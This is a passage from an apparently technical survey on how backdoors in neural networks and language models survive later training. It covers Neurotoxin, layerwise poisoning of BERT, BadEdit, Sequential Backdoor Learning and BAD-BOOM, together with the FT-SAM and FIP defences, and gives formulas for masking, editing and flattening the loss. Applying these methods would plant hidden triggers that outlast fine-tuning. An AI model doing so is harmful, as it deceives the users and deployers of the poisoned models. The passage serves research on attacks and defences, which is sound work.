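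The lifespans of 67 and 11 rounds given earlier are for next-word prediction with an LSTM, an older type of language model, after 40 attack rounds. The paper calls this a fivefold gain over the ordinary attack, although the ratio is closer to six. It also describes the method as doubling the durability of existing attacks, which fits the image tasks better. On those tasks, the lifespan rose from 116 to 279 rounds for CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

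Even within the Reddit task, the gain depended on the trigger and the length of the attack. With 100 attack rounds instead of 40, the backdoor's lifespans for three sets of trigger phrases were 235, 173 and 173 rounds, compared with 55, 108 and 159 for the ordinary attack. The advantage fell to 9% for the third set, which included phrases rare in the data. Honest users seldom train on such phrases, so even an ordinary backdoor lasts a long time.

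Shortening the trigger had the opposite effect. The researchers started with a three-word phrase that the model completed with an insult, then cut it to two words and finally to one common word. The ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 78 rounds to 54 and then 32, because updates from honest participants keep changing how the model represents a common word. Neurotoxin's lifespans were 123, 93 and 122, so its advantage grew from 1.6-fold to 3.8-fold. The dip to 93 probably means little, since the paper gives no spread over repeated runs, and changing the masked share from 5% to 3% raised the three-word trigger's lifespan from 123 to 187.

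### Why only a small share can be masked

The choice of $k$ matters a great deal. The table gives lifespans on Reddit after 80 attack rounds.

| Share of weights masked | Trigger set 1 | Trigger set 2 | Trigger set 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (ordinary attack) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
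| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Masking 1% to 5% of the weights made every backdoor last longer than the ordinary attack. At 15%, two of the three backdoors were less durable than the ordinary attack, and at 45% all three disappeared within 16 rounds. A few weights carry most of the honest update, so masking the first few percent protects the backdoor from most of the overwriting. Masking more weights adds little protection and takes away weights the backdoor needs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tune $k$ beforehand by simulating a single device, which requires some data similar to that of the honest users.

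Neurotoxin helped little where honest training hardly eroded the backdoor, as with film reviews and with GPT-2, a larger language model with 120 million weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. But their comparison doesn't isolate size, since the attack on the LSTM began in round 2,000 and the attack on GPT-2 in round 0.

Neurotoxin is also vulnerable to random noise. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, while Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin still lasted longer, but it lost a larger share of its lifespan, probably because the noise also altered the rarely changed weights that hold its backdoor. In another defence, the server applies only the largest entries of the combined update, which are the ones Neurotoxin tries to avoid. This weakened the attack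 on Reddit data but did not stop it.

### Replications and successors in federated learning

A later replication shows how much Neurotoxin's success depends on how much the attacker participates in training. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker one of 100 devices and a window of 50 rounds, so the server would select that device about five times. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, the ASR was 0.76%. The model never learned the backdoor, so this result doesn't measure durability. With ten attacking devices, the ASR rose to 63.5%, but several defences, including norm clipping, still kept it below 4%. Doubling the window to 100 rounds, again with ten devices, raised the ASR noticeably under several defences.

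Qin and colleagues attribute the gap to the original attacker taking part in 40 consecutive rounds, but that figure is for Reddit. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker took part in 200 or 250 rounds, so the difference in exposure was even larger than they suggest. Neurotoxin plants a backdoor slowly because it trains under a constraint, and an attacker with only a few rounds may do better with a different method.

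Qin and colleagues' own attack optimises the trigger instead of choosing the weights. It kept an ASR near 100% for 2,000 rounds under some defences, but part of this success may not come from a stored backdoor, because one of their optimised triggers also fooled a clean network 50.38% of the time. Researchers promoting two other rival attacks have also reported longer survival than Neurotoxin or similar attacks. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), attackers left after 400 rounds of training under a defence called FLAME. Neurotoxin's success rate then declined gradually, while the new attack's stayed high. *SPA* (2025) describes an attack on the network's internal features that held an ASR above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack, with no defence in place.

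*SDBA* (2024) also stores the backdoor in rarely changed weights, but it sets the share of weights to mask separately for each layer. In an LSTM, the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker masked 80% of the weights that process the incoming word and none of those that carry information over from earlier words. Masking 80% of the whole network would probably ruin Neurotoxin. The much larger share may work in SDBA because the unmasked layer remains free to hold the backdoor.

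*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to surveillance video. Four agencies jointly train a detector of crimes and accidents, and one of them teaches it to treat such events as harmless when the scene is dark. The attacker keeps only its changes to the 5% to 25% of weights that training updates least. If the code follows the published formula, this masks 75% to 95% of the network, far beyond the range that worked on Reddit. After the attack, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for at most 10 rounds, but it was above 25% in roughly 270 to 390 of the more than 900 rounds that followed.

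It is hard to say how much of this long tail is due to the backdoor. Even a clean detector will miss some events in dark footage, so a 25% miss rate may include many ordinary errors. Kaur and colleagues did not run the attack without the mask, so their results cannot show that using rarely changed weights made it last. Their two measures of duration are also inconsistent. For intermittent attacks under plain averaging, the success rate was above 25% in 336 rounds on average, yet it reportedly fell below 25% for good after 120. This is possible only if they smoothed the curve for the second measure.

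According to *FedSurrogate* (2026), Neurotoxin's stealth makes it harder to detect for defences that look for updates with an unusual direction or length. Many deployed systems cannot run such checks because they encrypt individual updates for privacy, so the server sees only their total.

### Layerwise weight poisoning: using the early layers

An attacker who publishes a pretrained language model needs a general rule about which weights fine-tuning changes little. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that fine-tuning changes later layers more than early ones. Ordinary poisoning measures the loss at the final output, so it puts most of the backdoor in the later layers, where fine-tuning can erase it.

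Their attack on BERT, a language model with a stack of layers, measures the loss after every layer. BERT keeps a summary of the whole text at a special position. Let $H^i$ be that summary after layer $i$ for a clean text with label $Y$, and $\hat H^i$ the summary for the same text with the trigger. One classifier $F$, shared by all layers, has to read the correct label from the first and the attacker's label $Y^T$ from the second:

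$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\Big[\ell\big(F(\hat H^i),Y^T\big)+\ell\big(F(H^i),Y\big)\Big]$$

(The paper's formula swaps the two summaries, which would teach the model to misclassify clean text and is evidently a misprint.) Because even the first layer has to produce the attacker's label, training can no longer put the whole backdoor in the later layers. The trigger can also be a combination of two rare word pieces, with extra training that makes each piece harmless alone. A defender who tests the vocabulary one entry at a time will find nothing.

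The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean film reviews at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the rate they had used for poisoning. With the new backdoor, the trigger still made the model misclassify 56.5% of short reviews as the target class, compared with 12.0% for ordinary poisoning and 18.0% for RIPPLe, an earlier attack designed to survive fine-tuning. A clean model made the same error on 8.9% of texts.

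To see where the losses occurred, they read a prediction from each layer of the fine-tuned model. The early layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the effect faded only in the top few layers. This supports the theory but also shows its limit, because the final answer has to pass through the layers that fine-tuning changes most.

### BadEdit: rewriting selected feed-forward weights

*BadEdit* (Li, Li et al., 2024) adapts a technique for correcting individual facts in a language model. The technique treats a feed-forward layer, a standard component of such models, as a memory. The text up to a given word produces a vector $k$, the key, and a weight matrix $W$ turns it into a vector $v=Wk$, the value, which influences what the model writes next. To plant a backdoor, the attacker edits $W$ so that the trigger's key gives a value that makes the model produce the output the attacker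 wants.

The attacker needs 15 example texts and copies of them with a rare word inserted as the trigger. For each triggered copy, it records the key at the trigger's position and searches for the value $v^*$ that makes the desired output most likely. With a single key, the edit to the matrix is

$$\Delta=(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}\big(C+kk^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The role of $C$ becomes clear when the edit is applied to the trigger's key:

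$$\Delta k=\frac{s}{1+s}\,(v^*-Wk),\qquad s=k^{\top}C^{-1}k$$

The number $s$ is large when ordinary text rarely produces keys like $k$. If $s=9$, the edit achieves 90% of the desired correction. The edit's effect on an ordinary key $k'$ is proportional to $k^{\top}C^{-1}k'$, which is small if the two keys have little in common. The full method uses many keys, spreads the correction over three consecutive layers, and adds a second edit to preserve performance on the clean task. On GPT2-XL, it took two minutes and changed about 2% of the model's 1.5 billion weights.

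The same algebra suggests why the backdoor might survive fine-tuning. A plain gradient step on clean text with key $k'$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\,e\,k'^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e$ is the gradient at the layer's output. The trigger's value then changes by $-\eta\,e\,(k'^{\top}k)$, which is close to zero if $k'$ is nearly orthogonal to the trigger's key $k$. BadEdit therefore relies on a direction that clean text seldom uses, rather than on individual weights staying unchanged, and the attackers choose rare words as triggers for this reason. The backdoor could still fail, because fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which changes the trigger's key.

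The table shows success rates before and after the user fine-tuned every weight on the full clean training set. The tasks were judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. GPT-J has 6 billion weights.

| Model and task | BadEdit | Ordinary poisoning | Layerwise poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, reviews | 100% → 100% | 73.7% → 22.2% | 91.2% → 4.8% |
| GPT2-XL, news | 99.95% → 99.9% | 30.8% → 3.5% | 5.2% → 0% |
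| GPT-J, reviews | 100% → 89.3% | 95.0% → 0% | 67.9% → 1.3% |
| GPT-J, news | 100% → 85.1% | 0% → 0% | 9.9% → 4.7% |

BadEdit's figures are impressive, but the comparison favours it. All three attacks had only 15 examples, so few that the rivals sometimes failed to plant a backdoor. With tens of thousands of examples, the rivals reached about 99% or more at release, but the paper does not report how those versions performed after fine-tuning. The paper's version of layerwise poisoning also trains only the first three or five layers, and its description does not mention the original method's defining feature, a loss after every layer. The near-zero results in the last column are therefore weak evidence against the original method.

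BadEdit also worked less well on the newer and mostly smaller models that Cui and colleagues tested, where its attack success rate at release was 49% to 69%.

### When the attacker guesses wrong

All of these attacks require the attacker to predict training that they do not control. A Neurotoxin attacker can at least observe the previous round, but someone who releases a finished model has to guess the user's data, learning rate and which layers the user will train. Some attackers avoid guessing by spreading the backdoor over many neurons.

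The learning rate is the easiest of these for a user to change. In the BERT experiments, all the attacks worked when the user fine-tuned at 0.00002, the rate used for poisoning. At 0.00005, still within the normal range for BERT, the ordinary backdoor and RIPPLe began to weaken, and at 0.00007 both were below 50%. Layerwise poisoning held up best. The researchers stopped at 0.0001 because the model no longer learned its task properly at higher rates, which limits how far a user can raise the rate to remove the backdoor.

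A mismatch between the attacker's data and the user's can remove the advantage altogether. When Li, Song and colleagues poisoned BERT with long film reviews and the user also fine-tuned on long reviews, the trigger moved 44.0% of texts into the target class. When they poisoned it with short reviews instead, the figure was 15.0%, not far above the clean model's 8.6%. Part of the problem was length, because a single trigger has little influence on a 230-word review. Inserting ten triggers raised the figure to 55.7% but made them easier to notice. On short reviews, however, poisoning with long ones worked almost as well as poisoning with short ones (51.0% against 56.5%).

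Changing the user's instructions weakened BadEdit's backdoor more than fine-tuning did. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the answer "Negative" with "Bad" in the review task, the ASR fell from 100% to 61.5% on GPT2-XL and 58.3% on GPT-J, without any further training. They also found that edits to the middle layers of GPT2-XL worked best and edits to the first ten layers worked poorly. However, they measured success right after the edit, so this result does not show which layers hold a backdoor best through fine-tuning. It does not contradict the finding that early layers change least during fine-tuning.

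An attacker can more easily guess which weights will stay unchanged when users freeze part of the model. The clearest measurement comes from Cui and colleagues' own attack, which optimises the trigger and does not select weights. They fine-tuned a backdoored model on mathematics and programming. The ASR dropped to 67% when they updated all the weights but stayed at 100% when they used a method that freezes some of them. The partly frozen model also kept its accuracy on film reviews, but it solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with 45.8% after full training. These experiments include no comparable test of BadEdit or layerwise poisoning, although a backdoor stored entirely in frozen weights would at least remain in place.

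Many users now go further and freeze the whole model. They train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights whose output is added to that of the frozen ones:

$$h=Wx+BAx$$

Here $W$ stays fixed and training changes only the much smaller matrices $A$ and $B$. Training leaves a backdoor's weights in $W$ unchanged, but the adapter can still learn to cancel the backdoor's effect. If the attacker instead hides the backdoor in a published adapter and the user continues to train that adapter, every weight that holds the backdoor can change.

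Users also combine adapters without any training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a single backdoored adapter for the feed-forward layers can be merged with several useful ones from public collections. The attacker only has to make sure that the backdoor still works after the other adapters' weights are added, and does not have to predict gradients.

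Adapters are also used in federated learning, but researchers have studied the durability of backdoors there much less. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated fine-tuning of language models, still called the effect of backdoors in that setting underexplored in October 2026. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning less than 10% of the training data, spread across honest participants, gave an ASR above 85%. An attacker who only poisons data cannot edit the updates, and so cannot apply Neurotoxin's mask. Even an attacker who controls a device would have to find weights that rarely change within the adapter, where all of the honest users' training takes place.

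## Measurements of the loss surface: backdoors in flat regions

Storing a backdoor in weights that rarely change works only if the attacker guesses correctly which weights those are. An attacker can instead make the backdoor tolerate changes to the weights. This requires a flat region, a set of neighbouring weight settings over which the backdoor loss $L_b$ stays low, so that fine-tuning can move the network some distance before the trigger stops working. The evidence for this idea comes from measurements of the loss around trained networks and from attacks that look for flat regions. Defenders use similar measurements, because ordinary backdoored networks often seem to lie in sharp regions, where the loss rises steeply in some directions.

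### How researchers measure the loss surface

A loss surface has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so researchers can only sample it. One way is the straight-line test that Pham and colleagues used to study forgetting, which samples points between the backdoored weights $\theta_B$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_F$:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_B+t\,\theta_F,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Ordinary backdoors fail along this line, but the ASR of the durable backdoor they designed stayed high throughout. This does not establish that the region is wide, because if fine-tuning hardly moved the weights, the line is short and would fit inside even a narrow region. The result also does not cover directions in which fine-tuning did not move the weights.

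Researchers can also move a model's weights in chosen directions and record how fast the loss rises. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this along two perpendicular directions for backdoored language models in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*. They found that ordinary poisoning often leaves a model in a narrow basin, a low-loss region with steep sides, so even a modest drift in the weights takes the model out of it.

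The result of such a test depends on the directions in which the weights are perturbed. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad basin that pretraining creates in language models, with smaller basins inside it for skills such as mathematics and coding. The 2026 version, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, reports that larger models tolerate random weight changes better, but that the loss still rises sharply in the worst-case directions. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the clean loss, which is neither a random direction nor the most harmful one, so random perturbations can make a backdoor look more durable than it is, and worst-case perturbations can make it look more fragile.

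A more compact measure is the curvature at a single point, given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature in any direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures over all parameter directions. A backdoor's durability depends on the curvature of the backdoor loss, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the clean loss.

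### The same drift in a sharp and a flat region

Suppose training has brought the backdoor loss to a minimum at $\theta^*$, and fine-tuning then moves the weights by $d$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so curvature is the first thing that matters:

$$L_b(\theta^*+d)\approx L_b(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H\,d$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a drift of length $s$ adds $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$ to the loss. The table compares two invented backdoors that both start at zero loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the attacker's output.

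| | Sharp region ($\lambda=100$) | Flat region ($\lambda=1$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss after a drift of 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the attacker's output after that drift | 14% | 98% |
| Drift that lowers this probability to 50% | 0.12 | 1.18 |

The same drift destroys one backdoor and barely affects the other. The last row also shows that reducing the curvature a hundredfold extends the tolerable drift only tenfold, because the loss grows with the square of the distance.

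The increase in loss also depends on the direction of drift. If a network has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a drift of 0.2 along the flatter direction adds only 0.02 to the loss, however sharp the other direction is. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* explains survival without curvature, through the backdoor loss at release and the interaction between the backdoor and clean gradients. The two accounts are compatible, because in the quadratic model the gradient of the backdoor loss after a drift $d$ is $Hd$, which depends on curvature. This gradient stays small in a flat region, so the next clean training step can do little damage to the backdoor. In a sharp region it grows quickly, and whether the backdoor survives depends on whether the clean gradient is aligned with it.

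### Sequential Backdoor Learning

Pham and colleagues' attack, Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL), trains a network in two steps. It requires a supply-chain attacker. In their experiments, they used 85% of each training set for the first step and 10% for the second, and gave the defender the remaining 5%.

The first step trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, with 10% poisoned, for 150 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. Instead of ordinary training it uses sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

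$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Finding the exact worst point would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it. It computes the gradient, moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient again there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights. In the quadratic example, the worst loss within distance $\rho$ of the minimum is $\tfrac12\lambda\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.05$, the value in the experiments, this is 0.125 in the sharp region and 0.00125 in the flat one, so SAM favours the flat region even though both have zero loss at their centre. (Some other attackers add random noise to the weights during training for a similar purpose.)

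The second step continues for 100 epochs on clean images alone, at a learning rate of 0.001. It imitates the fine-tuning that the network will undergo later, but with steps small enough to keep the backdoor. If $\theta_{B_0}$ stands for the weights after the first step and $D_1$ for the clean images, the new objective is

$$L(D_1;\theta)+R(\theta_{B_0},\theta)$$

where $R$ is a penalty for moving away from $\theta_{B_0}$. Pham and colleagues took several versions of it from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. One is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which uses

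$$R=\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{B_0,j})^2$$

$F_j$ is the Fisher information of weight $j$, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to that weight. It is large when a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the network's predictions. The attacker computes it on the mixed data, where the "correct" label of a triggered image is the attacker's target, so the penalty also protects the weights that the backdoor uses.

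Another version, A-GEM, stores 512 examples from the mixed data. At each step it computes the gradient $g$ on clean images and a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on 128 of the stored examples. If the two point in opposing directions, it replaces $g$ with

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}^{\top}g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{ref}}$. To first order, the clean step then leaves the loss on the stored examples unchanged. A third version, anchoring, penalises changes in the network's scores on clean images, and a "naive" version has no penalty at all.

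### Results on small images

The main test used a ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 images and a BadNets trigger (a 3 × 3 coloured square in the corner). The baseline was an ordinary backdoored network trained on the attacker's mixed and clean data together. The defender then tried plain fine-tuning at two learning rates, neural attention distillation, and FT-SAM. FT-SAM, which Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tunes on clean data with SAM.

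After FT-SAM, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 2.5%. The evaluators had removed images of the target class, so chance level was about 1% and little of the backdoor was left. With SBL, the ASR was 100% after each of these defences, and clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 92%. In a separate test, the ASR was still 100% after 200 epochs of fine-tuning.

Other triggers gave similar results. With a wavy-stripe trigger, FT-SAM left the ordinary backdoor at 0.51% and the SBL versions at between 98% and 99%. On German traffic signs, no SBL backdoor fell below 98%. On ResNet-20, a much smaller network, the striped SBL backdoors were lower, at 89% to 91%.

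### What each step contributes

Pham and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The table gives the ASR for the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, with EWC as the penalty wherever the attacker used the second step.

| Attacker's training | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Attention distillation | FT-SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 14.08% | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.5% |
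| SAM alone | 28.6% | 3.14% | 0.72% | 99.99% |
| Second step alone | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80% | 6.13% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Flatness alone, at least in the form that SAM produced, gave almost no protection against plain fine-tuning at the higher rate. The second step helped much more there but failed against FT-SAM. The researchers' own analysis suggests why the combination works. From the quadratic approximation they derive the bound

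$$L_0(\theta_F)-L_0(\theta_B)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_F-\theta_B\|^2$$

where $L_0$ is the loss on the mixed data and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest curvature at $\theta_B$. SAM should reduce the curvature, while the second step should reduce the distance the weights travel. A network that has already trained on clean data for 100 epochs has little left to learn from more of it, so its gradients are small. Measurements early in fine-tuning confirmed that gradients were much smaller for SBL than for ordinary backdoors.

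Pham and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is heuristic. It assumes that the mixed loss has zero slope at $\theta_B$, although the second step minimised the clean loss instead. They also infer the small curvature from the use of SAM, without measuring any eigenvalues.

A test of the second step's learning rate supports the importance of distance. When the attacker ran this step at 0.01 with no penalty, the ASR fell to 7.07% before the network reached any defender. At 0.005 or less, the ASR stayed at 100%, and the backdoor then survived the defender's fine-tuning at 0.01. Training at 0.01 therefore removed the SAM-trained backdoor only when the gentler clean training had not come first. With the EWC penalty, the attacker could run the second step at 0.01 and keep an ASR of 82.09%, but clean accuracy dropped to 85.32%. At the usual low rate, the penalty was unnecessary on CIFAR-10,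 since the naive version also reached an ASR of 100% with this trigger.

This protection may not hold if a user trains the network on a different task. The defender's images came from the same dataset as the attacker's, so the network already classified them well and the gradients on clean images started out small. The experiments do not test a network that has to learn new classes, which starts with a high loss and large gradients.

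The results in the FT-SAM column need a separate explanation. Pham and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives backdoor neurons large weights, which FT-SAM then shrinks, and that an attacker who uses SAM avoids creating them. The results may also arise because attacker and defender used SAM with the same radius of 0.05. A network trained to have a low loss everywhere within that radius is already close to the kind of network FT-SAM produces, so FT-SAM changes it little. FT-SAM computes its gradient a short distance from the current weights. In a sharp region, the clean loss can still be steep there, so FT-SAM moves the network further. A test in which the defender uses a larger radius than the attacker would help distinguish the two explanations.

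### Weaker results on ImageNet-10

SBL was less successful on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table again shows results for the BadNets trigger and the EWC penalty.

| Treatment | Ordinary: ASR | Ordinary: clean accuracy | SBL: ASR | SBL: clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.36% | 89.65% | 100% | 89.15% |
| Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | 6.71% | 73.27% | 99.83% | 87.08% |
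| Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 10.47% | 51.38% | 76.54% | 85.19% |
| Attention distillation | 5.23% | 41.03% | 74.03% | 73.69% |
| FT-SAM | 6.79% | 37.08% | 86.28% | 83.62% |

These backdoors weakened, but most remained dangerous. The choice of penalty also began to matter. With a trigger that blends a second picture into the whole image, the ASR after FT-SAM was 36.41% without a penalty, 46.79% with EWC and 62.95% with A-GEM.

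The ordinary network is a poor comparison here because the defences severely damaged it. At 37% clean accuracy, it misclassifies 63% of images, and if these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 7% of images land in the target class by chance. The 6.79% in the last row therefore means that the defences removed the backdoor along with most of the network's usefulness. The defender had only about 500 of the dataset's roughly 10,000 training images, so overfitting may explain part of the damage. SBL networks lost much less clean accuracy under the same defences. This fits the idea that their weights moved less, but it also means that their backdoors were tested less severely.

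### BAD-BOOM: smoothing the sensitive directions

Zhao and colleagues argue that SAM is not enough for language models because it gives every weight the same perturbation budget. In their view, the backdoor depends on a small, highly sensitive subspace, a limited set of directions among a billion or more. A perturbation of fixed length that spreads over all the weights barely changes them along those directions. The attacker may therefore conclude that a region is flat when the loss is still steep in the directions that matter to the backdoor.

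Their attack, BAD-BOOM, gives larger budgets to the weights on which the backdoor depends most. SAM searches for the worst loss inside a ball. A search inside an ellipsoid allows each weight its own scale $s_i$:

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\epsilon_i}{s_i}\right)^2\le\rho^2$$

Setting every $s_i$ to 1 gives SAM. BAD-BOOM uses Fisher information to set the budgets, with larger budgets for more sensitive weights. It then trains the model to keep the backdoor loss low throughout the ellipsoid. Like SAM, it uses a first-order approximation to find the point where that loss is highest.

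To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that a model has a billion weights, that one million of them carry the backdoor, and that the gradient is equally large for every weight. Under SAM, the part of the perturbation that falls on the backdoor's weights has a length of about $0.03\rho$. If those weights get $s_i=10$ and all others keep $s_i=1$, that length rises to about $3\rho$, roughly 95 times as much. The whole perturbation also becomes about three times as long, so part of any gain could come from stronger smoothing in general and not from better targeting of the backdoor's weights. A fair comparison would therefore include SAM with a larger radius.

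In practice, the gradient is larger for some weights than for others. SAM's own perturbation follows the gradient, so it is already larger for weights to which the loss is more sensitive. How much BAD-BOOM adds depends on how strongly the backdoor's weights stand out.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The researchers poisoned a set of 52,000 instructions with three kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, a single word, and discussion of a particular person. The attacker's target output was either an insult or a refusal to help. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on film reviews, school mathematics or general instructions, all without triggers. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that BAD-BOOM consistently kept a high ASR across these models, triggers and tasks while clean performance remained competitive. Unlike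 the SBL experiments, these included users who train on a different task from the attacker's.

It is uncertain how far this extends to larger models. If larger models have wider basins, as the tests with random perturbations suggest, an ordinary backdoor might last longer in them without any special training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* found no such trend in programming agents. Ordinary backdoors started with an ASR of 100%, which fell after 3,000 clean training updates to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. The largest model also belonged to a newer family, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The results do show that a wide basin for general abilities need not include a backdoor that the attacker planted with a few thousand examples.

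### Defences that look for sharpness or large weights

Zhu and colleagues developed FT-SAM after investigating why plain fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean data, and the ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The weights hardly changed because the network already fitted the clean images, so the gradients were small for all neurons, including those most involved in the backdoor. SBL's second step is designed to create the same situation.

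To find the neurons involved, the researchers compared each neuron's activity on clean images with its activity on the same images plus the trigger. The neurons that differed most tended to have larger weights. A defender does not need the trigger to see which weights are large, so FT-SAM uses size as a substitute. It applies SAM with an ellipsoid in which each weight's scale is its own absolute value:

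$$\min_w\;\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L_c(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|)$$

The approximate solution of the inner problem is

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\nabla L_c(w)}{\|T_w\nabla L_c(w)\|_2}$$

If two weights have the same gradient and one is twice as large as the other, FT-SAM perturbs the larger one four times as much. BAD-BOOM has the same structure, but its scales are set to protect the backdoor rather than disrupt it. Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.81%, while FT-SAM left 2.47% with clean accuracy at 92.10%.

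Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, base their defense on the curvature of the loss surface instead of weight size. They argue that a backdoored network reaches a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to learn two data distributions. For eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was between 514 and 718 before purification. Their method, FIP, brought it below 3 in four of these cases while reducing the ASR to between 0.4% and 3%.

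They also offer a theorem, but it supports less than the measurements do. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere on the surface. A larger constant allows a sharper minimum, but training may not end in one.

FIP adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning on clean data:

$$L_c(\theta)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

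The trace of the Fisher information matrix $F$ approximates the trace of the Hessian and takes much less computation, so the middle term pushes the network toward a flatter region. The last term preserves clean accuracy by discouraging changes to weights that matter for clean images. It has the same form as the EWC penalty in SBL, except that the defender computes $\bar F$ on clean data only, whereas the SBL attacker includes poisoned data and so also protects the backdoor.

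The fast version of FIP factorises each weight matrix and trains only its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In one layer, this reduces the number of adjustable parameters from 819,200 to 256. On CIFAR-10, FIP lowered the ASR by an average of 95.86 points and clean accuracy by 2.28 points, compared with 94.29 and 4.53 for FT-SAM. With only ten clean images, one per class, it reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 7.38%.

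One of Karim and colleagues' ablations weakens the case that the defence exploits sharpness. When they removed the smoothing term, the BadNets backdoor still fell to 5.54%, compared with 1.86% for the full method, and the blended backdoor fell to 4.74%, compared with 0.38%. Smoothing improved the result, but fine-tuning the singular values removed most of each backdoor without it. A pruning method with no smoothing term also lowered the largest eigenvalue, from 573.8 to 8.42 for BadNets. Low curvature therefore accompanies successful purification in these tests but may not cause it.

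### When the attacker has already smoothed the network

An attacker who trains with SAM removes the sign that these defences rely on. FT-SAM failed completely against SBL. Even when the attacker used SAM but skipped the second step, the ASR was 99.99% after FT-SAM, far higher than after plain fine-tuning.

FT-SAM may not have been at full strength in that test. When Pham and colleagues applied it to an ordinary blended backdoor, 33.13% of the backdoor's success rate remained, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported 4.91% for the same type of trigger. The two groups used slightly different networks and training schedules, so a better-tuned version might also have done more against SBL.

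Karim and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about FIP and smooths the network during poisoning. Stronger smoothing lowered the ASR at release from 100% to 76.04% and raised the ASR after purification from 1.86% to 6.95%. The share of the ASR that survived purification therefore rose from about 2% to 9%, but the defence still worked. This agrees with the ablation, in which most of FIP's effect did not depend on the smoothing term.

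The two outcomes probably differ because of the rest of the attacker's training. Karim and colleagues' attacker made the surface smoother but had no second stage of gentle clean training, which produced much of SBL's resistance. The drop in ASR at release also seems specific to their smoothing penalty, since SAM left the ASR of the CIFAR-10 backdoors at or near 100%. The FIP evaluation did not include SBL among its 14 attacks, and Pham and colleagues did not test FIP, so how well FIP would work against SBL is an open question.

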